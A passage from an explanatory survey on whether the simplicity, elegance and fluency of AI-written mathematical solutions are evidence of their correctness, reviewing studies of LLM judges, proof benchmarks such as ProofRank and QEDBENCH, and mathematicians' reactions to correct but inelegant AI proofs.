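The correct solutions never got more than half of the probability when the false ones followed a consistent rule. They got slightly less mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to be more probable. When the solutions were equally long, the correct ones got between 46.7% and 49.3%. When false solutions were more common than correct ones, the models preferred the false ones, in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions were false and in 90% when 80% were.

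### Was compression the reason?

Krestnikov ran two experiments to test whether compression explained the preference, and neither supported that explanation. In the first, the wrong solution to each problem followed one of several short false rules, picked at random. A model then has to store which rule each wrong solution follows, so compression should favour the correct solutions more as the number of rules grows. When the number of rules went from one to two, the proportion of comparisons won by the correct solutions rose from 47% to 79%. But their share of the probability stayed at 48%, and with ten rules it was only 39%. The correct solutions won more comparisons because the wrong solutions split their probability among more forms.

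The second experiment used a single false rule that added a number from a fixed table to the result of a multiplication. The table had 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers, and longer tables took more bits to describe. For the 86-million-parameter model, the shares were 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% respectively. The model didn't favour the correct solutions more when the false rule was longer, and Krestnikov withdrew the claim that it would.

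The rule with only one number in its table also counts against the broader conclusion that models don't filter out consistent falsehoods, because it was perfectly consistent and the correct solutions still had an advantage. Unlike the main false rules, it corrupted only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct, but Krestnikov couldn't say which property of a false rule determines the outcome.

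The remaining evidence suggests that it matters whether a model can predict the error. In a further experiment, with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solutions had a share of 54% to 57% against random slips. The share fell to between 43% and 45% when the last digit of a number in the problem determined the slip, a pattern the models could learn. The models may have moved towards the false answers, or only become less sure of the correct ones. The correct solution still beat the wrong one that the pattern selected.

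So the patterns that a network learns easily can include regular mistakes. A model's predictions of what should come next may help it reject a careless slip, but this experiment gives little reason to expect it to reject a mistake that many authors make in the same way. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are much larger and get further training. Many can also work through a problem before they answer.

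### Can models find the simplest explanation?

Commercial models prefer simple rules in at least some easy cases. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 saw strings of 0s and 1s, each with a label, and had to predict the label of a new string. The simple rule copied the first digit, and the complex rule took the majority of three other digits. GPT-4 used the simple rule when the examples fitted both, and the complex rule when they fitted only that one. This is sensible, but examples that fit both rules equally well can't show which is true. If the person writing the puzzles chose the complex rule half the time, GPT-4's preference would be no better than a guess.

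Coming up with a simple explanation is harder than choosing between two rules. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) gave models some facts about invented creatures and asked them to explain a set of observations. In one puzzle, rompuses and sarpers are both kinds of dalpist. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper, Jerry is a dalpist, and all three are "rainy". The simplest explanation is that all dalpists are rainy. A model could also answer that rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and Jerry is rainy, which explains everything but takes three hypotheses.

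Sun and Saparov counted how often a model's hypotheses explained all the observations, which they call weak accuracy, and how often they exactly matched the simplest set, which they call strong accuracy. They also scored the quality of each answer:

**quality = average uses of each proposed hypothesis ÷ average uses of each hypothesis in the simplest set**

An answer that leaves anything unexplained scores 0. In the example, "all dalpists are rainy" explains three observations. The longer answer uses three narrower hypotheses that explain one observation each, so it scores 1/3. When three people with graduate degrees picked the best of three answers by majority vote, this measure matched their choice 79% of the time.

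The puzzles became harder as Sun and Saparov added levels, such as kinds of rompus. One-level puzzles needed three hypotheses on average, and the models' accuracy was above 80%. Two-level puzzles needed only 3.5, but accuracy fell below 50% for every model except GPT-4o. Four-level puzzles needed 6.6, and the models explained all the observations at least 20% of the time but rarely found the simplest set of hypotheses. Difficulty varied even among puzzles with a single missing hypothesis. With four levels, Google's Gemma 3 27B had a weak accuracy of nearly 50% when it had to infer what kind of creature an individual was, but only around 10% when it had to infer that one kind belonged to another.

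In a revised version of the paper, GPT-5.4 and o3, two OpenAI models trained to reason at length, did consistently better than Meta's Llama 3 70B. But with both kinds of prompt that Sun and Saparov tried, they too found valid explanations more often than the simplest ones. Stronger models have come out since GPT-5.4, so the current gap may be smaller. Training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on similar puzzles raised its strong accuracy by 11 points on the easiest puzzles but only 1.5 on the hardest.

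Some of the failures were logical errors, such as concluding that all mammals are cats from evidence that all cats are mammals. Others involved needless complexity. For example, a model might correctly say that every gomper is rainy, then add that every dropant is rainy, although it already had the information that dropants were gompers.

The benchmark doesn't test whether simplicity leads to truth, because Sun and Saparov built the puzzles so that the simplest answer was the hidden one. In the dalpist puzzle, the simplest answer is also the riskiest, because it implies all three narrower hypotheses and adds that gergits are rainy, which nobody has observed. It therefore can't be more probable than the three together, for the same reason Popper gave about circles and ellipses. A model that gave the longer, more cautious answer would lose marks.

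### Do judges prefer text that is easy to predict?

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model:

**perplexity = exp(−average of ln P(token))**

Perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/2, and 4 if the probability is always 1/4. Low perplexity is roughly a model's version of processing fluency, and like fluency, it can come from truth or merely from a familiar style.

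In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) studied whether it affects LLM judges, using 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They first looked at how the judges treated their own answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to a rival's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the rival's.

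A biased judge's verdict is much better evidence when it goes against the bias. In these figures, GPT-4 chose its own answer in 94.5% of the cases where people preferred it and in 57.5% of the cases where they didn't, a likelihood ratio of 1.6. It chose the rival's answer in 42.5% of the cases where people preferred that one and in 5.5% of the cases where they didn't, a ratio of 7.7.

Wataoka and colleagues suspected that the judges were responding to familiarity. They couldn't get perplexities for GPT-4, so they tested this on six open models. Most favoured answers with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people did. For most judges, it made little difference whether they had written the answers themselves. Several of Meta's later Llama models also favoured low perplexity more than people did.

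*Who Judges Matters* (2026) examined judge models that favour answers from their own model family. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the same family and −1.38 for others, which corresponds to perplexities of about 2 and 4. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family bias by 61%. But this doesn't prove that predictability caused the bias, because good answers might be both easier to predict and more deserving of a high score.

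Multiple-choice questions help with this problem because their right answers are known. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) showed seven model judges a right and a wrong answer to each question, one in English and the other in another language. They told the judges to ignore the language. When the question was in English, most judges favoured the English answer whether or not it was correct.

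Predictability explained only part of this bias. The correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preferences. The language of the answers had a further effect, which was largest for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba. Zhou and colleagues note that their perplexity figures were noisy, so they may have underestimated perplexity's role. They also didn't study how reasoning before a verdict might change the result.

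Perplexity is not a good measure of elegance, either. Mathematicians tend to find ingenious proofs beautiful, and an ingenious step may well be hard to predict. A judge that relied on perplexity might therefore score such proofs lower.

Perplexity is also a weak detector of small errors. Suppose a proof has 40 tokens and a perplexity of 2, and one token is a correct exponent with a probability of 50%. A wrong exponent in its place might have a probability of only 1%. That should be a clear warning, but perplexity is an average over all the tokens, so it rises only to about 2.2 if nothing else changes. The difference between a judge's own family and other families was about ten times as large, so a judge that responded to overall perplexity could easily prefer a wrong proof in a familiar style to a correct one in an unfamiliar style. A later section covers the related biases towards formatting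 and length.

### Do models share people's taste?

If models have picked up experts' taste from their training texts, their judgments should at least agree with people's. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people recruited online and 12 models to rate how interesting school maths competition problems were, from 0 to 100. Each model's average ratings accounted for between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. When the people were randomly split into two halves, one half's average ratings accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, so the best models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

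Most models were much worse at matching the spread of people's ratings. GPT-5's ratings of a typical problem would have to move by an average of 21 points to match the human ones, compared with 9.5 points for one half of the human group to match the other. The models that reason at length also seemed to treat interest and difficulty as almost the same. Their difficulty ratings accounted for at least 90% of the variation in their interest ratings, compared with an average of 47% for people.

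Mishra and colleagues also surveyed 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad about what makes a problem interesting. The competitors rated the importance of possible reasons, including that the problem's statement is "simple and elegant". Their answers for each reason ranged from "not important" to "very important". When the researchers asked each model the same questions 50 times, most models gave only one or two of the available answers for each reason.

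Even the agreement on average ratings may not carry over to AI-written work. On model-written problems, the best model's ratings correlated only 0.34 with people's, so they accounted for about 11% of the variation in people's ratings. The study also involved no research mathematicians, and it covered problems, which, unlike proofs, are neither correct nor incorrect.

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried three ways of predicting choices that people had already made, including which answers they accepted on a mathematics question-and-answer site. The first used computer programs that checked features of the text, the second added written criteria for an LLM judge to apply, and the third trained a model on the texts and choices.

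The written criteria included "brief, inevitable, clear argument", which is close to elegance as defined here, and "every inference warranted, no jumps", which is closer to correctness. Criteria like these would rank an accepted answer above one that wasn't accepted about 65% of the time. The programs that checked correctness did so at most 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model could therefore learn to predict which answers people accept without learning much about which are correct. People weren't necessarily accepting wrong answers, since most of the answers may have been correct, or the programs may have been poor at finding errors.

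Written criteria also missed part of people's taste. In the mathematical tasks, they didn't account for between 8% and 26% of the preference that the trained model could predict. When the trained model and the criteria favoured different answers on the question-and-answer site, people had accepted the model's choice 1.4 times as often as the criteria's. Spangher and colleagues tested several other explanations for this gap, but they don't claim that it represents tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words.

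The closest comparison with expert mathematicians comes from Mathlib, the largest library of mathematics in Lean. Its reviewers often send back a valid proof because it is clumsy or repeats something already in the library. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) collected 218 pairs, each with an author's first submission and the revision that Mathlib accepted. Six models scored every version separately on five qualities, including clear structure and good use of existing results. The table shows how often they gave the accepted version a higher score.

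| Judge | Agreement with reviewers |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.2% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 70.2% |
| Inkling Small | 69.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 63.5% |

In one pair, the author had proved again from scratch a result that Mathlib already contained, and the accepted revision replaced the argument with a single line. All six judges could search Mathlib, and they marked the first version down every time. Mathematicians call this kind of economy elegant, and the judges had a good reason to favour it, because the longer argument duplicated a proof already in the library.

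The judges' verdicts were less stable overall. When Caldwell ran a judge again on the same proofs, between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts changed. The best score may also be slightly inflated, since Caldwell used Claude Sonnet 5 to select pairs with significant differences. Mathlib is public, so the judges may have seen some of the accepted versions in training, which would make those versions more familiar.

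None of this measures how well the models' judgments track truth. Caldwell's judges scored qualities other than correctness, which Lean checks separately, so even perfect agreement with the reviewers would not give a likelihood ratio for correctness.

A model's agreement with experts can make its taste evidence of correctness only if the experts' taste is itself evidence. Suppose experts call half of the correct proofs and a quarter of the wrong ones elegant, a likelihood ratio of 2. If a model agrees with the experts 80% of the time on every kind of proof, it will call 50% of the correct proofs and 35% of the wrong ones elegant, a ratio of about 1.4. If the experts had also called half of the wrong proofs elegant, the model's ratio would be 1, even if it agreed with them every time.

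## Are the simpler and more elegant answers that models write more often correct?

Comparing right and wrong AI-written answers to the same question is a direct way to test whether simplicity is evidence of correctness, but the results so far conflict. In competition mathematics, wrong solutions often look simpler than right ones, because a solution that skips the hard part is easy to follow. In everyday questions about cause and effect, the simpler explanation has more often been right.

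### ProofRank

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison in mathematics. Its benchmark, ProofRank, has 382 problems, most of them from school-level competitions. Each problem has a known final answer, but the models also had to write out a full justification. The main results cover 13 models.

To measure conciseness, Petrov and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to shorten each solution as far as it could without changing the logic. They then calculated

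**compressibility = words in the original ÷ words in the shortened version**

A 600-word solution that shrinks to 300 words scores 2, as does a 200-word solution that shrinks to 100. A long solution can therefore count as concise if the problem needs a long argument. Of two solutions to the same problem, the one with the lower score wins, unless the scores are within 10% of each other.

GPT-OSS-120B also compared pairs of solutions on computational ease and cognitive simplicity. Computational ease means avoiding heavy algebra and long lists of cases. Cognitive simplicity means that the argument is easy to follow, with familiar techniques and few hard-to-see connections. Two further measures describe a model's behaviour over several attempts. Diversity is the variety of approaches it takes to a problem, and adaptivity is how often it can solve a problem using a technique the user requests.

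Of these, computational ease comes closest to elegance, though they aren't the same. When three of the researchers and an outside annotator compared pairs of solutions, their judgments of elegance correlated with their judgments of computational ease at 0.51, and hardly at all with conciseness. One problem asked how many rooks fit on a grid of 2025 × 2025 cells if no rook may attack four others. Two models gave the right answer, 8,096, which is the number of cells around the border. One solution, at 653 words, showed that each rook inside the border forces a different border cell to stay empty, so the total can't exceed the number of border cells. The other, at 526 words, counted the rooks at the ends of rows and columns. Both annotators called the longer solution more verbose, but also more elegant and more insightful.

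Petrov and colleagues turned the pairwise results into ratings like those of chess players. Apart from a correction for judges that favour whichever solution they see first, the formula is

**chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d/400))**

where d is A's rating minus B's. The gap between the best and worst models was 242 points for cognitive simplicity, which means that the best would win 65% of the time. For conciseness the gap was about 1,800 points, or 99%.

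In the main results, they compared two solutions only if both were correct. A solution counted as correct only if it reached the known answer and GPT-OSS-120B judged every step to be justified. They added this filter because models that fail to solve a problem often write "elegant-looking but incorrect proofs".

The most accurate model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 93.4% of the problems and ranked second for conciseness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked first for conciseness but solved 72.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 60.7% and its solutions were on average 3.5 times as long as necessary. Qwen3.5-397B had the lowest accuracy of the 13 models, at 29.3%, but the fourth-highest rating for computational ease. Petrov and colleagues attribute that rating to its pursuit of elegant ideas, especially in geometry, where other models tended to rely on laborious calculations.

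Across the 13 models, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.4 with every measure except adaptivity. Its correlation with adaptivity was 0.89, but a model gets credit for adaptivity only when its solution is correct. With so few models, correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 could easily be due to chance. They also reflect only the style of correct solutions, because the incorrect ones had been filtered out. A model's incorrect solutions could have been much simpler than its correct ones without affecting these correlations.

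### Putting the wrong solutions back

Petrov and colleagues then repeated the comparisons using all solutions, both correct and incorrect. They left out adaptivity, so each model had four ratings. For the five most accurate models, 18 of the 20 ratings fell, while for the other eight, 26 of the 32 rose.

The table shows how accuracy correlates with the published ratings when the 13 models are put in order on each.

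| Measure | Correct solutions only | All solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 0.23 | −0.05 |
| Computational ease | 0.25 | −0.27 |
| Cognitive simplicity | 0.22 | −0.77 |

The change is greatest for cognitive simplicity. When wrong solutions are included, the models whose solutions are easiest to follow tend to be wrong most often. Qwen3.5-397B, the least accurate model, has the highest cognitive simplicity rating. This negative correlation seems to come from the wrong solutions, because if weaker models wrote everything in an easier style, the correlation would probably have been negative for correct solutions too.

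This happened with Step-3.5-Flash, which solved 34.3% of the problems. Including its wrong solutions raised its four ratings by 142 to 326 points. Petrov and colleagues found that these wrong solutions often gave a very general argument that didn't work. Such arguments have little algebra and few steps, so they compare well with a correct solution that deals with every difficulty.

Leaving out a necessary step can make a solution look simpler even when its final answer is right. When Petrov and colleagues required only a correct final answer and allowed gaps in the justification, 50 of the 52 ratings moved in the same direction as before, though 39 of them moved by less.

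These results suggest that in a mixed collection of competition solutions, judging a solution to be cognitively simple could be evidence that it is wrong (a likelihood ratio below 1). They don't establish this, because the ratings describe models rather than the single solution a reader usually has to assess.

The published ratings can't be converted into a likelihood ratio, but a researcher could calculate one from the individual solutions and verdicts behind them. The researcher would take every pair in which exactly one solution was correct and count how often the judge called the correct one simpler. If the judge did so in 40% of those pairs, the ratio would be 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67. Petrov and colleagues have released their code and benchmark, so anyone without the original solutions and verdicts could generate new ones.

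The result would depend on who decided which solutions were correct. Petrov and colleagues compared their filter with GPT-5.4 on a sample of 200 solutions and settled the disagreements by hand. The filter was right 93.5% of the time, but 10 of its 13 errors were solutions it accepted despite a missing step. Those solutions may well look simple, and counting them as correct would make simplicity seem more reliable than it is. The Open Proof Corpus, a collection of AI-written proofs from ETH Zurich and the Sofia research institute INSAIT, would be a better starting point because human experts marked the proofs. Other people or models could then judge the same proofs for elegance without seeing the marks.

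### What happens when a user asks for simplicity

A user can also tell a model to write more simply. Petrov and colleagues told 11 of the models to change one quality at a time and measured how accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| Instruction | Median change | Worst-affected model |
|---|---|---|
| Easier to follow | −1.8 | −14.7 |
| Harder to follow | −1.1 | −11.8 |
| Less computation | −2.3 | −13.4 |
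| More computation | +0.5 | −13.4 |
| Shorter | −5.5 | −15.6 |
| Much shorter | −10.9 | −31.7 |

Asking for brevity lowered scores the most. The models left out difficult steps or asserted them without proof, so their solutions no longer counted as complete. Under the strongest instruction to be brief, GPT-5.6 Sol fell the most, from 93.4% to 61.7%, but Gemini 3 Flash gained 5 points.

Asking for an easier proof reduced the typical model's accuracy about as much as asking for a harder one, which suggests that neither style does much harm in itself. A request for brevity is different because it encourages the model to cut justification along with padding.

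The reason a proof is short therefore matters when judging whether it is correct. GPT-5.6 Sol's ordinary solutions were among the most concise, and nearly all were correct. Its solutions were much less reliable when it was told to be as brief as possible. Developers can also train a model to prefer brevity, which a later section covers.

### When the simpler explanation was right

Simplicity did better in an earlier test of everyday reasoning. In *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models, all now long out of date. They gave the models questions with two possible answers and asked them to explain each answer as a series of if–then steps.

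For example, suppose the question is why a pavement is wet, and the choices are that it rained or that a shop closed. The rain explanation takes one step, which is that if it rains, the pavement gets wet. To defend the other answer, a model might write that if the shop closes, the owner cleans up; if the owner cleans up, the owner uses a hose; and if the owner uses a hose, the pavement gets wet. This explanation takes three steps and introduces an owner and a hose.

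Dalal and colleagues chose between the two explanations with a scoring system called IBE-Eval, named after "inference to the best explanation", the philosophers' term for accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence. It had two measures of parsimony. Depth is the number of rules a logic program needs to get from the premise to the conclusion, and drift is the number of nouns in the explanation that don't appear in the question or answer. It also measured whether the logic was consistent, how strongly each "if" supported its "then", and how much the explanation hedged with words such as "probably".

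The table gives the range of results over the three models and two sets of questions. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What the system used | Chose the right answer |
|---|---|
| Consistency | 51–55% |
| Depth | 53–67% |
| Drift | 57–67% |
| Strength of each step | 56–66% |
| Hedging | 56–70% |
| Everything combined | 70–77% |

When one answer is right and the other is wrong, a success rate of 67% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2 (67 ÷ 33), and 77% to a ratio of 3.3. The lowest ratio for depth was only 1.1. The combined system was more accurate than GPT-3.5 acting as a judge, which was right between 43% and 63% of the time. People were right at least 90% of the time.

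Part of the combined score came from hedging, which is a matter of tone, since a model could remove every "probably" without changing its argument. Without that measure, the system was right 68% to 73% of the time, so it kept most of its advantage over guessing.

Consistency was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones because the models could build a logically consistent case for either. On average, the cases for wrong answers had 6% more depth and 10% more drift. Each extra assumption is another claim that might be false, as with the unnecessary particle in an earlier section.

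However, the test was unusually favourable to simplicity. Every model had to argue for both answers, so it often had to invent something to connect the wrong cause to the effect. A model answering a normal question defends only one answer, and there may be no rival explanation to compare it with. Depth also counted the steps needed to reach the conclusion, whereas in ProofRank a wrong solution could look simple because it never properly reached its conclusion.

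### Reasoning length and difficulty

Studies since 2025 have found that when a model attempts the same question several times, the attempts with shorter reasoning (the working it writes before it answers) are more often right. One plausible explanation is that models write more when they have made a mistake or got stuck. If so, the finding may not apply to finished proofs, which can leave out false starts. ProofRank, for example, scored only the final solution.

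These studies compared attempts at the same question, which controls for difficulty. Harder questions tend to need longer answers, and models get more of them wrong, so comparing answers to different questions can make short answers look more reliable even if length is irrelevant. It can also hide a real advantage of short answers if models respond to hard questions with a brief guess.

The table shows two invented collections, each with 1,000 answers to easy questions and 1,000 to hard ones. In collection A, 80% of the easy answers and 20% of the hard ones are short. In collection B, the proportions are reversed.

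| | A: short answers right | A: long answers right | B: short answers right | B: long answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 90% | 90% | 95% | 85% |
| Hard questions | 30% | 30% | 40% | 25% |
| All questions | 78% | 42% | 51% | 73% |

In collection A, short answers are right far more often overall, but only because most of them answer easy questions. In collection B, short answers are right more often on both easy and hard questions, but less often overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

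The overall figures are still useful to someone who can't tell how hard the questions are. In collection A, 65% of the right answers and 27.5% of the wrong ones are short, a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. But someone who knows whether a question is easy or hard learns nothing more from the length of the answer. So a ratio measured on a mixture of easy and hard questions may be useless when a person or model samples several solutions to one question and keeps the neatest.

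ProofRank avoids most of this issue because each comparison is between two solutions to the same problem. But weak models solve mainly the easier problems, so their correct solutions are rated on an easier set. Petrov and colleagues checked whether this mattered by ranking the models again on only the 131 problems that at least nine of the 13 models had solved. The order barely changed, with correlations of at least 0.95 between the old and new rankings.

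### Correct proofs that mathematicians disliked

AI models have now produced proofs in research mathematics that are correct but unattractive. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians launched First Proof, which tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions the contributors have found but not yet published. Nikhil Srivastava, one of the organisers, contributed the fourth of the first ten problems. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) lists the company's attempt at this problem among five that it thought had a high chance of being correct.

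Srivastava later gave a lecture about an AI proof of the result. Orzel, who once taught Srivastava physics, reports in *Beauty Is a Trap?* that Srivastava acknowledged the proof was correct but used words including "repulsed" to describe reading it. Srivastava and his students had found a proof that makes one large jump by restating the problem in terms of a different mathematical object, and the rest then seems inevitable. The AI proof was a series of valid steps with no story to connect them, and Orzel summarizes the reaction to many of them as "Yes, you can do that, but why?"

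For the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten new problems and recruited 30 expert referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that they told the referees to give most weight to correctness. A correct and comprehensible solution was to receive "minor revisions" at worst, however bad the writing. The referees' reports are useful here because a referee could dislike a proof and still pass it. Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed.

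Several of those 17 were inelegant or poorly explained. Two systems solved a problem about lattices that had taken its human authors four to five months. The referees found no errors in either proof, but one called the first unmotivated and difficult to check line by line, and another said the second had its "conceptual underpinnings stripped out". The report calls part of another correct solution inelegant because that part worked through an approximation without explaining the idea behind the calculations. A correct solution to a topology problem was far too long and never defined one of its main terms.

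One rejected solution was generally lucid and readable, but it had only a vague paragraph appealing to "standard arguments" where the most important step should have been. An attractive solution to the topology problem did succeed. Some referees thought it was the closest to a mathematician's own work, and it proved a stronger result than the other systems' solutions.

Abouzaid and colleagues noticed that AI solutions often explained routine steps in meticulous detail and hurried over the hardest one. The overall length of such a proof is a poor guide to its correctness, because the step most likely to contain an error may be covered only briefly. One rejected solution, to a problem about random processes, relied on a published theorem as if it held everywhere, but the theorem holds only "almost everywhere", meaning that there may be exceptions with zero probability. Like the student's misplaced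 square in the first section, the mistake took up very little space, and the referees thought a non-expert would have trouble finding it.

The organisers asked the referees to comment on the quality of the exposition, but the referees didn't score elegance, so their reports don't give a likelihood ratio either. The reports do show that experts can find a proof ugly without finding anything wrong with it.

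Erdős problem 1196 had a different reception. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as {6, 10, 15}. Paul Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that if every number n in such a set is at least x, the sum of 1/(n log n) over the set is at most 1 plus an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, had proved this with about 1.399 in place of 1. In spring 2026 Liam Price, an amateur, obtained a proof of the conjecture by asking ChatGPT for one.

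In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), on the blog What's new, Terence Tao explains the idea in the form that he and his co-authors later gave it. A path starts at a large number, which is repeatedly divided by a randomly chosen factor until it reaches 1. Each number on the path divides the one before, so the path contains at most one member of any primitive set. The probabilities that the path contains each member of the set therefore add up to at most 1. If every n has a probability of at least about 1/(n log n) of being on the path, the conjecture follows, so the task is to find a rule for choosing factors that makes these probabilities high enough.

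Earlier work had in effect always divided by the largest prime factor, which takes 12 to 4. The new rule allows division by any prime or power of a prime, q, with

**chance of dividing n by q = log p ÷ log n**

where p is the prime that q is a power of. For 12, the possible choices are 2, 3 and 4, with chances of 28%, 44% and 28%. They add up to 100% because 2 × 3 × 2 = 12. This small change removes the loss that had kept earlier bounds above 1. Tao and his co-authors have used the method to settle other open conjectures and to shorten some existing proofs.

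Lichtman thought ChatGPT's proof was elegant but badly written. Physics World quotes him calling it a "Book Proof", Erdős's highest compliment. But in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, he calls the raw output "quite poor" and says that an expert had to work out what it meant. A reader who judged the proof by its writing would have underrated it, even though it was correct.

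Lichtman's praise isn't independent evidence that the proof was right, since he gave it after studying the argument. Tao likewise calls the method "very natural" in retrospect. He says AI tools made it very fast to find and check the proof, but turning it into a coherent exposition was slower and needed experts. The elegance of an AI proof may therefore become clear only after people have understood it, and by then they have other reasons to believe it.

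Mathematicians' taste may have delayed the solution. Tao told Scientific American that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves. Nature reports that Lichtman compared the AI's approach to a chess opening that players had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention". In Orzel's account of the lecture, Srivastava said there were two obvious ways to begin, and mathematicians preferred the one that led to clever tricks early on. The successful proof started the other way. A judge that had learned this preference and used it to choose which unfinished attempts to continue might have dropped the one that worked.

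## Do AI graders reward polish over correctness?

AI graders pass many flawed proofs, and some give higher scores to answers with denser notation or neater formatting. Most of the evidence concerns surface polish, which researchers can vary by adding bullet points or technical terms without changing the argument. It is much harder to make an argument more elegant without changing anything else, and few have tried. A grader's preference for polish therefore doesn't show that elegance would mislead it too.

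If a grader gave full marks to the student's faulty one-line proof, the proof's presentation or neat idea might have raised the score, or the grader might have missed the misplaced square.

### How often do graders pass flawed proofs?

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour et al., 2026) tested AI graders on university mathematics. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems in ten subjects, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking them. A faultless proof scored 1, one with a small oversight scored 0.9, and one with a single contained error scored 0.75. Proofs needed at least 0.9 to pass, and the experts passed 67.7% of them. Seven models then graded the same proofs.

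Meta's open model Llama 4 Maverick gave the most inflated scores. It averaged 0.90, compared with the experts' 0.80, and in combinatorics its scores were 0.36 higher than theirs. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro was only 0.035 too high on average. In complex analysis, however, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues think this is because the experts let authors skip standard steps and the models didn't.

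The table shows likelihood ratios based on three graders' results. A proof counts as sound if the experts passed it. For GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, the share of sound proofs each passed is calculated from its overall pass rate.

| Grader | Sound proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a passed proof is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 91% | 38% | 2.4 | 83% |
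| DeepSeek-V3 | 88% | 40% | 2.2 | 82% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98% | 75% | 1.3 | 73% |

Llama 4 Maverick passed three-quarters of the flawed proofs, so a pass from it was weak evidence that a proof was sound. A pass from GPT-5.2 Pro was stronger evidence, but it would not be enough where most proofs are wrong. The experts passed only 27% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's combinatorics proofs. If GPT-5.2 Pro were still 2.4 times as likely to pass a sound proof as a flawed one in that set, a proof it passed would have a 47% chance of being sound.

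These graders were judging correctness, so the ratios don't apply to judgments of elegance. Some of the flawed proofs were also nearly right, since a single isolated error was enough for a proof to fail.

Gonzalez and colleagues tested some other explanations for the generosity. The graders were still generous when asked for a pass or fail instead of a score. They also didn't strongly favour proofs from their own model family. The largest such effect was 0.03 after adjusting for the experts' scores. In some runs the graders also wrote a critique. They often described a serious flaw but still gave a passing or overly generous score, so the generosity wasn't always due to missed errors.

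### Dense notation and sophisticated methods

Some of the generosity may come from how a proof looks. Mathematicians usually write formulas as commands in LaTeX, a typesetting system, so a proof full of symbols and equations has a high density of LaTeX. Gonzalez and colleagues found that this density correlated weakly with the scores from Qwen 2.5 Max (0.17) and Llama 4 Maverick (0.16). For GPT-5.2 Pro the correlation was −0.04, which could easily be due to chance.

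These effects are small, with density accounting for no more than 3% of the variation in either generous grader's scores. Gonzalez and colleagues don't describe adjusting these correlations for the experts' scores, so the denser proofs may have been slightly better. GPT-5.2 Pro's result is some evidence against this. Its scores correlated fairly well with the experts' (0.69), so they should have risen with density too if dense proofs had been much better.

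Graders can also give too much credit for the method. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) built a grader called ProofGrader from OpenAI's o3 model. They tested it on 435 AI-written solutions to 145 competition problems, which experts had marked from 0 to 7. They also read 50 solutions that ProofGrader had misgraded by two points or more in at least some runs. It tended to give too much credit to solutions that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used a sophisticated framework, such as a specially designed transformation, even when the central claims were false. It also treated some fatal errors as minor gaps.

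Rewarding sophisticated transformations is closer to rewarding elegance than rewarding dense notation is, because a transformation is part of the argument. But a sophisticated transformation isn't necessarily elegant. It may reduce a hard problem to an easy one in a single step, or it may only add complexity. Ma and colleagues also didn't compare these solutions with equally wrong ones that used plain methods, so the extra credit may have had another cause. They say they didn't assess elegance.

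Ma and colleagues found that ProofGrader was about as likely to be too generous as too harsh, giving too much credit in 10.8% of cases and too little in 12.2%. The harsh marks often came from counting one flaw twice, penalising an early slip in an otherwise correct proof, or taking marks off for not justifying every small step.

### Judging the author by the style

Older models relied more visibly on style. In *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024), Stephan, Zhu and colleagues asked open models such as Llama 3.1 70B to judge whether both, one or neither of two answers to a mathematics question was correct. Stephan and colleagues then correctly predicted 70% to 75% of the verdicts from simple features of the language, such as common sequences of nouns and verbs, without following any of the reasoning.

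This doesn't mean style determined 70% of the verdicts. Someone who always predicted the most common verdict would also be right fairly often, and an answer's style may reveal which model wrote it. The judges seemed to favour better models. When only the weaker of two models had the right answer, the judges' accuracy was often below 20%.

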